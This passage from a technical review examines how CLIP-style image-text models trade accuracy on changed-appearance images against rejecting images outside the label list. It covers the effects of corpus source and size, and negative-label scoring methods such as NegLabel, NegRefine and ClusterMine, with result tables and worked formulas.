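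Zhang and colleagues also varied the strength of a similar penalty based on the energy score, again with CIFAR-10. They report using the same settings as for their main results, but the numbers don't match, so the results of this experiment are best compared only with each other.

| Penalty weight | Error on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55% | 20.57% |
| 0.0001 | 9.46% | 14.69% |
| 0.001 | 10.32% | 13.54% |
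| 0.01 | 16.43% | 8.15% |
| 0.1 | 24.38% | 6.11% |

Rejection improved at first with no loss of accuracy, but lowering FPR95 by the last two points reduced accuracy on noisy images by eight points.

### Using separate quantities for labels and rejection

DUL tries to avoid the conflict by having the network represent two kinds of uncertainty. For each image, the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over possible label probabilities. With three labels, its parameters might be (8, 1, 1) or (80, 10, 10). Both give an average prediction of 80%, 10% and 10%, but the first distribution is much more spread out, which indicates more uncertainty about those percentages.

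The system takes the label from the average prediction and uses the spread to decide whether to reject the image. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a network on out-of-list images to increase the spread while keeping the average prediction close to what it was before. The network can then reject an image without making its label probabilities more even. DUL is therefore consistent with the theorem, which applies to classifiers that use even predictions as the sign of an unfamiliar image.

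DUL kept or slightly improved accuracy on noisy images in all three cases in the table. On CIFAR-10, another method, POEM, rejected unfamiliar images better, with an FPR95 of 3.32% compared with DUL's 5.89%, but its accuracy on noisy images was 78.89%, nine points below DUL's. On CIFAR-100, DUL's accuracy on noisy images varied by more than three points between runs, so its small advantage over ordinary training there isn't reliable.

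Zhang and colleagues contrast DUL with SCONE, an earlier method by Bai and colleagues that treats the conflict as a trade-off to balance. On CIFAR-100, SCONE preserved accuracy on noisy images, at 56.73%, but its FPR95 was 47.60%, compared with 12.49% for DUL. The comparison may be unfair to SCONE, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that no images with a changed appearance were available for fine-tuning.

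None of these networks is an image-text model, and random noise is a much simpler change than turning a photograph into a sketch. Zero-shot CLIP also isn't trained on images to reject, the step that caused the damage. The *COOkeD* tests with renditions and corrupted photographs showed that it has some trouble telling changed appearance from novelty. They don't show whether making CLIP more tolerant of renditions would also make it accept more new objects. Fine-tuning CLIP to reject unfamiliar images, however, adds the kind of training that harmed the conventional networks, and a test on ordinary photographs might not reveal any harm.

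## Do larger pretraining corpora widen or narrow the gap?

CLIP-style models usually become more accurate and better at rejecting images outside the listed categories as their training sets grow, but their calibration improves less steadily. The source of the data often matters more than the amount, and few comparisons change only the amount.

### Three measures that can move apart

Whether the gap widens or narrows depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose researchers train one model on a small corpus and another on a large one, with these invented results:

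| | Small corpus | Large corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on listed images | 60% | 75% |
| Average confidence on listed images | 60% | 75% |
| Average confidence on out-of-list images | 45% | 55% |

The second model is more accurate. Its average confidence also differs more between the two groups of images, by 20 points instead of 15, so its AUROC is probably higher. But it is more confident than the first model about images that fit none of the labels, so a user who kept the old 50% threshold would probably accept more of them.

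Researchers often publish accuracy and AUROC for models trained on different corpora. They mostly report confidence as calibration error, which covers only images from the listed categories, so the evidence on how confident these models are about images from other categories is indirect.

### Accuracy and rejection within one data source

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) made the broadest comparison in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*. They tested 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 ImageNet classifiers trained without captions. The CLIP models were pretrained on either WebImageText (WIT), OpenAI's private collection of 400 million image-text pairs, or LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, in versions of 80 million, 400 million and about 2 billion pairs.

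The labels came from ImageNet, and the images to reject were plants, textures, two collections of scenes, and ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Among zero-shot models from the same source, the more accurate ones were also better at rejecting these images. The relationship was weaker among the ordinary classifiers, and there was no clear one among the fine-tuned models.

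Tu and colleagues later expanded the study to 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned models. Adding 25 models trained on subsets of CommonPool, another web collection, extended the range to less accurate models. They also tested on NINCO, the hand-checked set without ImageNet objects, and found the same pattern.

To separate the effects of source and quantity, they plotted each model's accuracy against its AUROC and fitted a line to each group. The lines have the form

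$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. An improvement from 98% to 99% therefore counts for more than one from 50% to 51%.

Models trained on different amounts of LAION data fell on one trend line, and OpenAI's models fell on another. Tu and colleagues conclude that the trend depends on the source of the data, not the quantity. More data can still move a model up its line by making it more accurate.

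For example, suppose a model has 60% accuracy and 85% AUROC, and $b$ is 0.6. If more data from the same source raises its accuracy to 70%, the line predicts an AUROC of about 88%. A different source that raised $a$ by 0.15 would also give an AUROC of about 88%, but with accuracy still 60%.

On three of the five original test sets, models trained on OpenAI's data rejected unfamiliar images better than LAION-trained models of equal accuracy. OpenAI hasn't released the data, so outside researchers can't easily find out why.

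The source of the training data also affected how accurate the models were under changes in appearance. LAION models did relatively well when an object had an unusual shape, while OpenAI's models did relatively well with unusual poses and backgrounds. Again, models trained on LAION corpora of different sizes followed the same trend.

### The same network with different data

Tu and colleagues also compared corpora with the network architecture fixed. MetaCLIP selects and balances web data using a list of metadata. DFN chooses image-text pairs using a network trained on high-quality data, and "CommonPool, filtered" chooses them using a trained CLIP model. The table gives their results, which they rounded to whole percentage points.

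| Network | Corpus | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 61% | 84% | 65% | 13% | 5% |
| ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP-400M | 67% | 85% | 62% | 9% | 8% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 64% | 85% | 64% | 13% | 5% |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 70% | 88% | 52% | 12% | 7% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool-L | 43% | 73% | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool-L, filtered | 53% | 77% | 81% | 11% | 7% |
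| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 68% | 86% | 59% | 17% | 6% |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP-400M | 76% | 89% | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 72% | 88% | 52% | 11% | 4% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 78% | 91% | 39% | 7% | 4% |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool-XL | 72% | 87% | 54% | 3% | 4% |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool-XL, filtered | 75% | 88% | 54% | 8% | 3% |

The larger LAION corpus raised accuracy by 3 points for ViT-B/16 and 4 for ViT-L/14. It lowered FPR95 by 1 point for ViT-B/16 and 7 for ViT-L/14. Replacing LAION-2B with DFN-2B had a bigger effect, raising accuracy by 6 points for both networks and lowering FPR95 by 12 points for ViT-B/16 and 13 for ViT-L/14.

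With both networks, training on MetaCLIP-400M also gave higher accuracy and a lower FPR95 than training on LAION-2B, even though LAION-2B has more than five times as many pairs. Filtering CommonPool shrank the corpus but made the models more accurate, and it didn't raise FPR95 in either case.

One rough measure of the gap is a model's accuracy minus the share of out-of-list images it rejects. With ViT-L/14, the gap narrows from 27 points on LAION-400M to 24 on LAION-2B. With ViT-B/16, it grows from 26 to 28, but rounding could account for that. DFN-2B has smaller gaps of 17 and 22 points. There is no sign here that larger corpora generally widen the gap, although the measure compares unlike quantities, since the share rejected depends on the threshold.

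The accuracy figures are averages over seven test sets, which include sketches, artistic renditions and other unusual images. Models with better training data therefore recognised more listed objects across varied appearances, and also rejected more out-of-list images. However, the rejection tests used ordinary ImageNet photographs as the images to accept, so they didn't test whether a model could accept a sketch of a dog while rejecting a photograph of a wolf.

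Across the 12 rows, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.98. It is still 0.94 without the two CommonPool-L models, which are much less accurate than the rest. The correlation between accuracy and ECE before temperature scaling is about −0.05. For these models, accuracy therefore helps predict how well a model separates listed from out-of-list images, but not how well calibrated it is.

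OpenAI's data also does well on recognition for its size. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained models on LAION with a recipe close to OpenAI's. Their ViT-L/14 reached 75.2% on ImageNet after training on LAION-2B, while OpenAI's reached 75.5% with 400 million pairs. The LAION model did better at image retrieval, which means finding the image that matches a caption, with 71.1% against 61.1%.

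They also fitted the formula $E = \beta C^{\alpha}$, where $E$ is the error rate, $C$ is the total training compute, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. For ImageNet, $\alpha$ was −0.11 for models trained on LAION data and −0.16 for OpenAI's models. Ten times as much compute would cut the error by about 22% with LAION data and 31% with OpenAI's. On ImageNet variants with changed appearance, the reductions would be about 26% and 42%. The estimate for OpenAI's data is less certain because it rests on only three models.

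### Calibration depends on the source and the quantity

Earlier research found that CLIP models were better calibrated than other classifiers, but Tu and colleagues point out that this research mostly used models trained on OpenAI's data. When they added models trained on LAION data, the advantage was no longer consistent. Models trained on LAION-80M were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and LAION models with similar accuracy could have quite different calibration errors.

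One possible reason is repetition. A model that sees the same 80 million pairs hundreds of times may learn to match images and text with more confidence than its accuracy on new images justifies. ViT-L/14's ECE fell from 17% on LAION-400M to 11% on LAION-2B, which fits this idea, but ViT-B/16's stayed at 13%. Nobody has isolated repetition as the cause in these comparisons.

Filtering can improve accuracy while making calibration worse. In the table, filtering CommonPool-L raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 10 points, but it also raised the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 6% to 11%. Filtering CommonPool-XL raised ViT-L/14's accuracy by 3 points and its ECE from 3% to 8%.

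Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's temperature to suit a set of labelled images, removes much of this variation. Tu and colleagues used half of ImageNet's validation set to choose the temperature and the other half to test it. Scaling changes the model's confidence but not the label it predicts.

After temperature scaling, more accurate CLIP models generally had a lower negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. Zero-shot CLIP models were also better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to images with a changed appearance, including ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers get them wrong. Other models didn't show a clear improvement there.

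However, temperature scaling increased ECE for the two unfiltered CommonPool models, from 6% to 7% and from 3% to 4%. Differences this small could come from rounding.

Adjusting the model's temperature also has no effect on rejection with MCM, which uses its own temperature instead. A temperature that gives the right average confidence on ImageNet photographs can still give high confidence to images that fit none of the labels, because it was chosen without any such images.

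### Fine-tuning and prompts can break the trend

Changes that make a model more accurate don't always make it better at rejecting out-of-list images. Fine-tuning on ImageNet generally made CLIP more accurate, but some of the fine-tuned models rejected these images less well than the zero-shot originals. Fine-tuning also increased calibration error on every test set, although a few models became better calibrated.

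The loss in rejection may come partly from the score used to detect unfamiliar images. Tu and colleagues used MCM for zero-shot models and the largest softmax probability for fine-tuned ones. In Ming and colleagues' tests, changing only the score on a trained classifier reduced FPR95 by 24 points, so the fine-tuned models might have done better with another score.

Some of the models were fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K, which has about 12,000 categories, before being fine-tuned on the usual 1,000. This extra step improved rejection on every test set, including NINCO, but it hardly changed accuracy and didn't improve calibration.

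Tu and colleagues also tried three less conventional ways of fine-tuning four of OpenAI's models. CoOp learns the wording around the category names, Tip-Adapter uses stored example images, and FLYP continues training with CLIP's own contrastive loss. All three improved accuracy and the rejection of unfamiliar images. FLYP made calibration worse, while the other two left it about the same.

Changing the prompts can move accuracy and rejection in opposite directions. With five of OpenAI's models, using one template for each category instead of the usual 80 generally lowered accuracy but improved rejection on NINCO and reduced calibration error. Prompts written by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, raised accuracy without improving rejection or calibration. Each model's corpus and encoders stayed the same, so a single model can show a trade-off that does not appear when corpora are compared.

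### More data usually comes with more training

Cherti and colleagues varied corpus size separately from the number of training examples. They used LAION corpora of 80 million, 400 million and 2.32 billion pairs, and trained each model on 3, 13 or 34 billion examples, counting repeats. The table shows how many times each pair would be used in training.

| Examples seen in training | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.32 billion pairs |
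|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 38 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| 13 billion | 163 | 33 | 5.6 |
| 34 billion | 425 | 85 | 15 |

For the two smallest networks, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, moving from 400 million to 2 billion pairs made no difference or lowered accuracy when training stopped at 3 or 13 billion examples. The larger corpus was clearly better only after 34 billion. At 13 billion examples, the networks had seen each pair about 33 times with the smaller corpus and about six times with the larger one, and the extra repetition evidently did them little harm.

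Corpus size can also limit the gains from longer training. Increasing training from 13 to 34 billion examples hardly improved ViT-L/14's retrieval on the 400-million-pair corpus, but produced a clear gain with 2 billion pairs.

The comparison by Tu and colleagues keeps the architecture fixed but doesn't match the length of training. Some of the difference between LAION-400M and LAION-2B may therefore come from longer training rather than more varied data. Cherti and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments, but they measured recognition and retrieval, not rejection. Applying MCM to the models they released would give a much cleaner estimate of how the amount of data affects rejection.

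Their experiments also help explain why corpus size didn't shift the trend. They trained ViT-B/32 on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B and found no significant difference from training on LAION-400M. The two corpora seem to be samples of nearly the same material, so making the corpus bigger adds more of the same mixture, while moving from LAION to OpenAI's data or DFN changes it.

Model size complicates the comparison further. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained all 30 combinations of five image encoders and six text encoders on corpora of 3 million and 12 million pairs. With 12 million pairs, the largest image encoder gave the best zero-shot results once the text encoder was large enough. With 3 million, it wasn't the best, apparently because it overfitted. The measured benefit of a larger corpus therefore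 depends on the size of the image encoder.

For most of the image encoders, enlarging the text encoder improved zero-shot performance up to a point and then lowered it. Classifiers trained on the image features didn't get worse in the same way. So the image features can remain as good while matching the class names less well, and MCM depends on those matches. Char and colleagues recovered the lost performance by regularising the text encoder more strongly, with a larger penalty on its weights. Their corpora are tiny by current standards, and they didn't test rejection.

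### Scale improves features slowly

To study scale, Li and colleagues compared 12 models of several kinds, from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to the DINOv2 ViT-G/14. For each model, they trained the "oracle" classifier described earlier, which learns from both listed and out-of-list images.

When the images to reject came from ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error fell as models became larger and their training data more varied, but Li and colleagues call the rate "extremely slow". They also compared six practical scores that had no access to the out-of-list images beforehand, and the best score for each model was consistently worse than the oracle. Using the out-of-list images to choose the most useful feature directions removed much of this difference. Larger models therefore contained more information about unfamiliar images than the practical scores could capture.

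These 12 models differ in network size, training method and data, so the figure can't isolate the effect of the corpus. The number of training images is also a poor guide by itself. With texture images to reject and the largest softmax probability as the score, a CLIP ViT-B/16 had an FPR95 of 65.7% and a DINOv2 ViT-B/14 had 53.5%, although DINOv2's corpus of 142 million images is only about a third the size of OpenAI's. The much larger DINOv2 ViT-G/14, trained on the same corpus, reached 48.0%, so more data can't explain that further improvement.

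### Larger corpora contain more of the test categories

A larger corpus probably contains more pictures of the plants, scenes and objects that the model is later supposed to reject. Better results may then come from training on more images of those things, so they don't establish that the model can detect things absent from its training data.

Captions about wolves help a model tell wolves from dogs, so MCM is more likely to reject a wolf when the list of labels includes "dog" but not "wolf". The model gets no such help with animals that are absent from the corpus.

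Li and colleagues found a clear case of this in a separate test of 54 models. AUROC generally rose with ImageNet accuracy, but above about 75% accuracy it varied more and depended more on the pretraining data. Some of the best models had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the images in ImageNet-OOD, so the supposedly unfamiliar images were already in their training data. Their AUROC jumped although their accuracy hardly changed.

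This may also explain part of the benefit of fine-tuning on ImageNet-12K. ImageNet-12K comes from the same large collection as ImageNet-O, one of Tu and colleagues' test sets, so its categories may overlap with the images to reject. Overlap can't easily explain the whole benefit, because rejection also improved on test sets from other sources.

To test a model on concepts unseen in pretraining, researchers would have to search the corpus for the concepts as well as for copies of the test images. Cherti and colleagues used image fingerprints to look for such copies in LAION and found little or no overlap. But a new photograph of a wolf would pass this check even if the corpus contained thousands of other wolf photographs, so removing duplicates doesn't make the concept unseen.

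This overlap is useful when the only task is to decide whether an image belongs to a listed category. A pet-sorting program, for example, benefits if the model has learned about wolves. The overlap becomes a problem when someone takes the same result as evidence that the model would notice a new species or a newly invented device.

### What growth does for rare concepts

Some concepts appear in captions constantly and others almost never. If a concept appears in a fraction $p$ of all pairs, a random corpus of $N$ pairs contains about $pN$ examples of it. The probability that the corpus contains none is

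$$P(\text{absent}) = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The table compares corpora of 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs. Its figures are calculated as if the pairs were independent, which isn't quite true of the web, where pictures of the same thing often appear together.

| Concept appears once in | Examples in 400 million | Examples in 2 billion | Chance of none in 400 million | Chance of none in 2 billion |
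|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million pairs | 400 | 2,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 100 million pairs | 4 | 20 | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 1 billion pairs | 0.4 | 2 | 67% | 14% |
| 10 billion pairs | 0.04 | 0.2 | 96% | 82% |

A larger corpus includes a few examples of some concepts that were previously absent, but it multiplies the examples of common and rare concepts by the same factor. The first concept in the table therefore still has 100 times as many examples as the second. If recognition improved by the same amount each time the number of examples doubled, both concepts would gain equally, and the gap would narrow only once the common one had little room left to improve.

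Growing the corpus at random is also an inefficient way to help a rare concept. Raising the second concept from 4 examples to 400 this way would take a corpus of 40 billion pairs. Searching for pairs that mention it could require far fewer, if enough of them exist. A small amount of well-chosen data might correct weaknesses like CLIP's trouble with handwritten digits, which were almost absent from its 400 million pairs.

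MetaCLIP's balancing is one way to change the mixture, and it may help explain why MetaCLIP-400M did better than LAION-2B. But Tu and colleagues report averages that don't separate rare concepts from common ones, so the improvement could have come from something else.

The system may wrongly reject a photograph of a rare mushroom whose name is on the list, because the photograph matches the name poorly. It may also accept the photograph under the name of a common relative if the right name is missing, as in the earlier chanterelle example. More training examples of rare concepts could reduce both errors, which fits the finding that recognition and rejection improve together. A larger corpus would help little with concepts it still lacks, and a test made up mostly of common categories wouldn't reveal this.

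### Results from newer models

Two newer models, SigLIP 2 from Google and Perception Encoder from Meta, learned from billions of images. De la Jara and colleagues used MCM to test versions of both that are similar in size to CLIP-B/16. The results depended heavily on the label list.

With 200 ImageNet categories on the list, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder both made fewer errors than CLIP on the similar images in SSB-hard and NINCO, and SigLIP 2 made the fewest. With the dishes in Food-101 on the list, SigLIP 2 made more errors than CLIP on all four collections of images to reject. With MNIST's ten digits on the list, SigLIP 2 did far worse than CLIP on all six collections, which included everyday scenes and textures as well as letters. Perception Encoder did worse than CLIP on the letters but better on most of the photographs.

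The newer models differ from CLIP in more than their training data. SigLIP 2, for example, inherits SigLIP's yes-or-no loss, which might help when rejecting images by raw similarity. These results don't show whether it does, because they all use MCM.

In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) compared rejection methods across 12 sets of public CLIP weights. Their method, also called ClusterMine, finds suitable labels in a large vocabulary and had a higher AUROC than MCM with all 12. They conclude that CLIP's ability to capture the listed concepts doesn't depend on scale. But they use "scale" to mean data, model size and compute together, and their figure orders the models by ClusterMine's performance, so it can't show the effect of a larger corpus.

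They also tested how well a model trained on a very large corpus copes with changed appearance. The model was a ViT-H trained on DFN-5B, a filtered corpus of about 5 billion pairs. They kept the same six collections of images to reject and varied the listed images. These are the averages for MCM:

| Images to accept | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 92.46% | 35.22% |
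| Newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2) | 89.31% | 48.97% |
| Sketches | 89.13% | 55.74% |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 83.66% | 68.28% |
| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 72.20% | 76.80% |
| Corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 76.24% | 89.99% |

MCM did well on ordinary photographs. Its AUROC on NINCO was 88.78%, compared with 83.4% for the larger ViT-G in the earlier tests, although the prompts and temperatures may differ. But a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the sketches also accepts more than half of the out-of-list images, and one that accepts 95% of the corrupted photographs also accepts 90% of the out-of-list images.

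Training on about 5 billion pairs didn't remove the conflict. These results can't show whether the larger corpus reduced it, because they don't include the same test on a model trained on less data.

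## Can rejection be added without losing breadth?

Several methods improve CLIP's ability to reject unfamiliar images without changing the labels it assigns. They compare each image with extra words that stand for things outside the list of categories. Part of the conflict between rejection and breadth must therefore come from the scoring method rather than the embedding space. Other methods add training, and some of them also raise accuracy, but they can tie the system to a fixed list of categories.

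Adding rejection can reduce breadth by making the system worse at naming listed categories, or by preventing users from adding new category names without labelled images. Published tests often miss these problems. *COOkeD* reports that evaluations of zero-shot rejection typically ignore classification accuracy.

### Listing more categories

When Miller and colleagues added related WordNet names to ImageNet's list of classes, both accuracy and rejection got worse, even though a list that named everything would leave no image outside it.

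The test can show only the drawbacks of a longer list. All the photographs came from ImageNet's own categories, so an added name could never be the right answer. In practice, some images would show the added categories, and the longer list would let the model name them. A fairer test would include photographs of those categories.

The same extra names can also serve as reasons to reject an image instead of as possible answers. If the list contains "dog" and the system treats "wolf" as a negative label, it can reject a wolf without having to offer "wolf" as a category.

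### Adding random words

Miller and colleagues tried this with meaningless negative labels. Some were random strings of two to eight characters, such as "braxl". Others were random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the embeddings of the listed names. The system rejected an image if one of these negatives matched it better than every listed name did.

The table shows the effect of adding 2,500 negatives. Without them, every model makes 50,000 open-set errors, because the test removes each photograph's correct label and the model has no way to reject the photograph.

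| Model | Accuracy, no negatives | Accuracy, random words | Errors, random words | Accuracy, random vectors | Errors, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 57.3% | 35,092 | 58.6% | 40,497 |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 61.2% | 37,738 | 62.9% | 41,210 |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 58.2% | 34,360 | 63.4% | 49,866 |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 69.0% | 26,110 | 21.1% | 2,258 |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 68.4% | 22,872 | 71.9% | 33,349 |
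| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 69.1% | 21,230 | 78.4% | 49,032 |

Adding random words lowered accuracy in every model, and the trade-off worsened as more were added. Based on the counts, the first 500 words removed between 7 and 10 errors for each correct answer lost, while the next 2,000 removed only 3.5 to 5.

A stricter threshold also removes errors but rejects some correct answers, so adding random words as negative labels is useful only if it removes errors that a threshold would miss. For CLIP and ALIGN, the random words mostly removed errors that already had low scores. For ImageBind, they also removed errors with high scores. When the threshold is strict enough that 95% of accepted answers are correct, adding 2,500 random words reduces the number of correct answers CLIP keeps from about 1,050 to about 460, but raises ImageBind's from about 1,900 to 2,800.

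Random vectors had much less predictable effects. They barely changed CoCa's results, but they made SigLIP reject most of the images it had previously labelled correctly. SigLIP's area under the precision-recall curve still rose from 76.2% to 90.1%, because that measure counts only the correct answers that remain after rejection.

The object detector Detic is an even more extreme example. With 100 extra random vectors, it made no open-set errors and its rejection measures all reached 100%. But it kept only 371 of its 14,670 correct detections, and its mean average precision fell from 39.1% to 0.7%.

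With the same number of random vectors, another detector, OV-DETR, reduced its open-set errors from about 1.49 million to 356,000, while its mean average precision fell only from 43.0% to 42.6%. ViLD's mean average precision rose slightly with 100 random words, but the detector became worse at separating correct detections from errors.

Some random strings worked much better than others as negative labels. For ImageBind, "awy" was especially good at attracting images that belonged to no listed category. This suggests choosing negative labels instead of drawing them at random.

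### Choosing words that are unlike the list

NegLabel, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, chooses its negative labels from WordNet. It needs no training and no example images:

1. Take WordNet's nouns and adjectives and encode each with CLIP's text encoder.
2. Compute each word's similarity to every listed name, and summarise these similarities by their 95th percentile.
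3. Keep the 10,000 words for which this figure is lowest.
4. Compare each image with the listed names and the negative labels together.

The score is the share of the softmax that goes to the listed names:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s_i/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(\tilde{s}_j/\tau)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the image's similarity to the i-th of K listed names and $\tilde{s}_j$ is its similarity to the j-th of M negative labels. The full method also divides the negative labels into 100 groups, computes a score for each group and averages the results.

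NegLabel uses a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01, the same as CLIP's own. With MCM, a temperature this low is a problem when two listed names are similar, because some of the probability for "dog" goes to "puppy" and the score drops. NegLabel adds the two probabilities together, so similar names on the list do not lower its score.

The earlier example compared photographs of a dog and a teapot with the names "dog", "cat", "horse", "car" and "boat". The best similarity was 0.30 for the dog and 0.24 for the teapot, and the other names trailed by the same amounts in both cases, so MCM gave both photographs 21%. Without negative labels, the formula above would give both 100%.

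Suppose we add "crockery", "volcano" and "cathedral". The dog photograph has a similarity of 0.18 to each, while the teapot has 0.29 to "crockery" and 0.17 to the others. Dividing every term by the exponential for "dog" gives

$$S_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1.03}{1.03+3e^{-12}} \approx 99.998\%$$

$$S_{\text{teapot}} = \frac{1.03}{1.03+e^{5}+2e^{-7}} \approx 0.7\%$$

The method can work even if none of the negative labels fits the teapot. If 10,000 negative labels all had a similarity of 0.18 to both photographs, the dog would score about 94% and the teapot about 4%. The negative labels would then act as the "none of these" option that CLIP lacks. But if the teapot's similarity to the negative labels were also 0.06 lower than the dog's, the two photographs would again get the same score.

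Jiang and colleagues say that NegLabel does not affect classification, because CLIP still picks the label from the listed names alone. Comparing each image with the negative labels takes about 10 million arithmetic operations with CLIP-B/16 and usually adds less than 1% to the running time. Users can still change the list of names, but they then have to reselect the negative labels, which takes a few minutes.

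NegLabel differs from the random-word tests partly in how errors are counted. If a photograph of a daisy scores higher on a negative label than on "daisy", Miller and colleagues count a lost correct answer. NegLabel still labels the photograph "daisy" but may reject it, so the user doesn't get the label in either case. FPR95 still compares methods fairly, because it lets every method reject 5% of listed images. A method with a lower FPR95 accepts fewer unlisted images for the same number of listed ones, though it may reject different listed images.

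### Negative labels that fit listed images

*NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) examines which listed images these methods reject. It focuses on CSP, an extension of NegLabel that uses WordNet's adjectives to build broader negative labels. The table shows four ImageNet photographs that CSP wrongly rejected, with CLIP's similarity to the correct name and to the most similar negative label.

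| Correct name | Similarity | Best negative label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy | 0.319 | Blue-eyed African daisy | 0.348 |
| Beach | 0.275 | Costa Rica | 0.315 |
| Bee | 0.302 | Tickseed sunflower | 0.319 |
| Necklace | 0.289 | Pinnate-leaved item | 0.291 |

An African daisy is a kind of daisy, so it should never have been a negative label. The selection rule probably helps explain the mistake. With 1,000 listed names, using the 95th percentile excludes the 50 most similar names, so a word can be very close to "daisy" and still count as dissimilar to the list. CLIP also tends to give higher similarities to specific names than to general ones, which makes an image from a listed class more likely to match the subcategory.

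The beach wasn't in Costa Rica. Ansari and colleagues suggest that CLIP associates the country with pictures of beaches, perhaps because such pictures were common in its training data. The bee was sitting on a flower and the necklace was shaped like a leaf, so both descriptions were reasonable in those cases.

NegRefine removes any negative label that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, classifies as a proper noun or as a subcategory of any of the ten listed names most similar to it. Ansari and colleagues didn't rely on WordNet's hierarchy because it puts "African daisy" and "daisy" at the same level.

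That doesn't help the bee, because a flower isn't a kind of bee. NegRefine therefore joins the best listed names to the best negative labels and checks whether the combined phrase fits better than the negative label alone. The similarity rose from 0.319 for "tickseed sunflower" to 0.344 for "bee and tickseed sunflower". The comparison is another softmax, and with a temperature of 0.01 it gives

$$\frac{\exp(34.4)}{\exp(34.4)+\exp(31.9)} \approx 92\%$$

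If the added name made no difference, the result would be 50%. NegRefine takes the highest value over 25 such pairs, doubles it and adds it to the NegLabel score. This may work less well for images that resemble a listed category without belonging to it. For example, "husky and wolf" might fit a photograph of a wolf better than "wolf" alone, even though no husky is present.

Ansari and colleagues compared the methods using the same CLIP-B/16 model and the full list of ImageNet categories. They avoided the older collections of scenes and textures, in which many images show ImageNet categories. The figures in the table are FPR95, and "cleaned sample" means the images from 12 older test sets that remained after a manual check.

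| Method | Plants | OpenImage-O | Cleaned sample | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.20% | 41.03% | 57.79% | 79.33% | 52.59% |
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 28.62% | 41.22% | 68.70% | 35.11% |
| CSP | 1.54% | 28.94% | 38.75% | 68.65% | 34.47% |
| NegRefine | 1.47% | 23.85% | 33.18% | 61.96% | 30.12% |

Negative labels nearly eliminated the errors on plants. WordNet contains many plant names and ImageNet lists few plants, so at least one negative label usually fits a plant photograph. NINCO is much harder, and even NegRefine accepted 62% of its images.

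*COOkeD* found that NegLabel did worse than MCM on textures and aerial photographs. With CLIP-B/16 and a list of 23 textures, NegLabel's AUROC for similar but unlisted textures was 55.0%, compared with 61.8% for MCM. For similar aerial photographs, it was 65.9%, compared with 71.9%. Textures may be difficult because a photograph of a texture usually also shows an object. If "striped" is on the list, a photograph of a zebra should be accepted, but NegLabel may reject it if "zebra" is one of the negative labels.

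*NegAS* (2026) uses a language model at an earlier stage, to propose negative labels for object detectors from the listed names. It then compares each proposed label with every listed name in the text embedding space. These labels could be closer to the listed names than NegLabel's distant words are, which might help with similar objects but would also make overlaps like the African daisy more likely.

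### Finding the categories in the images

ClusterMine, by Adaloglou and colleagues, works without the user's list. It starts with unlabelled images of the kind the system should accept and sorts them into 4,000 clusters using CLIP's image features. It then matches each image to the best of about 79,000 WordNet nouns and adjectives, and the most common match in each cluster becomes that cluster's name. These names, about 1,500 for ImageNet, form the list, and every other word becomes a negative label. The score is the same as NegLabel's, but without the groups.

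The vote removes names that fit only a few odd images. It also reduces the African daisy problem, because "African daisy" is added to the list if it wins the vote in a cluster of daisy photographs. This may be why ClusterMine works best with all the remaining words as negatives, whereas NegRefine improves by removing some.

With ViT-H, a much larger model than CLIP-B/16, ClusterMine had an average FPR95 of 25.26% over six collections of images to reject, compared with 35.22% for MCM. NegLabel had 42.19% with its usual 10,000 negative labels and 35.31% with 40,000, the number Adaloglou and colleagues chose to improve NegLabel's results.

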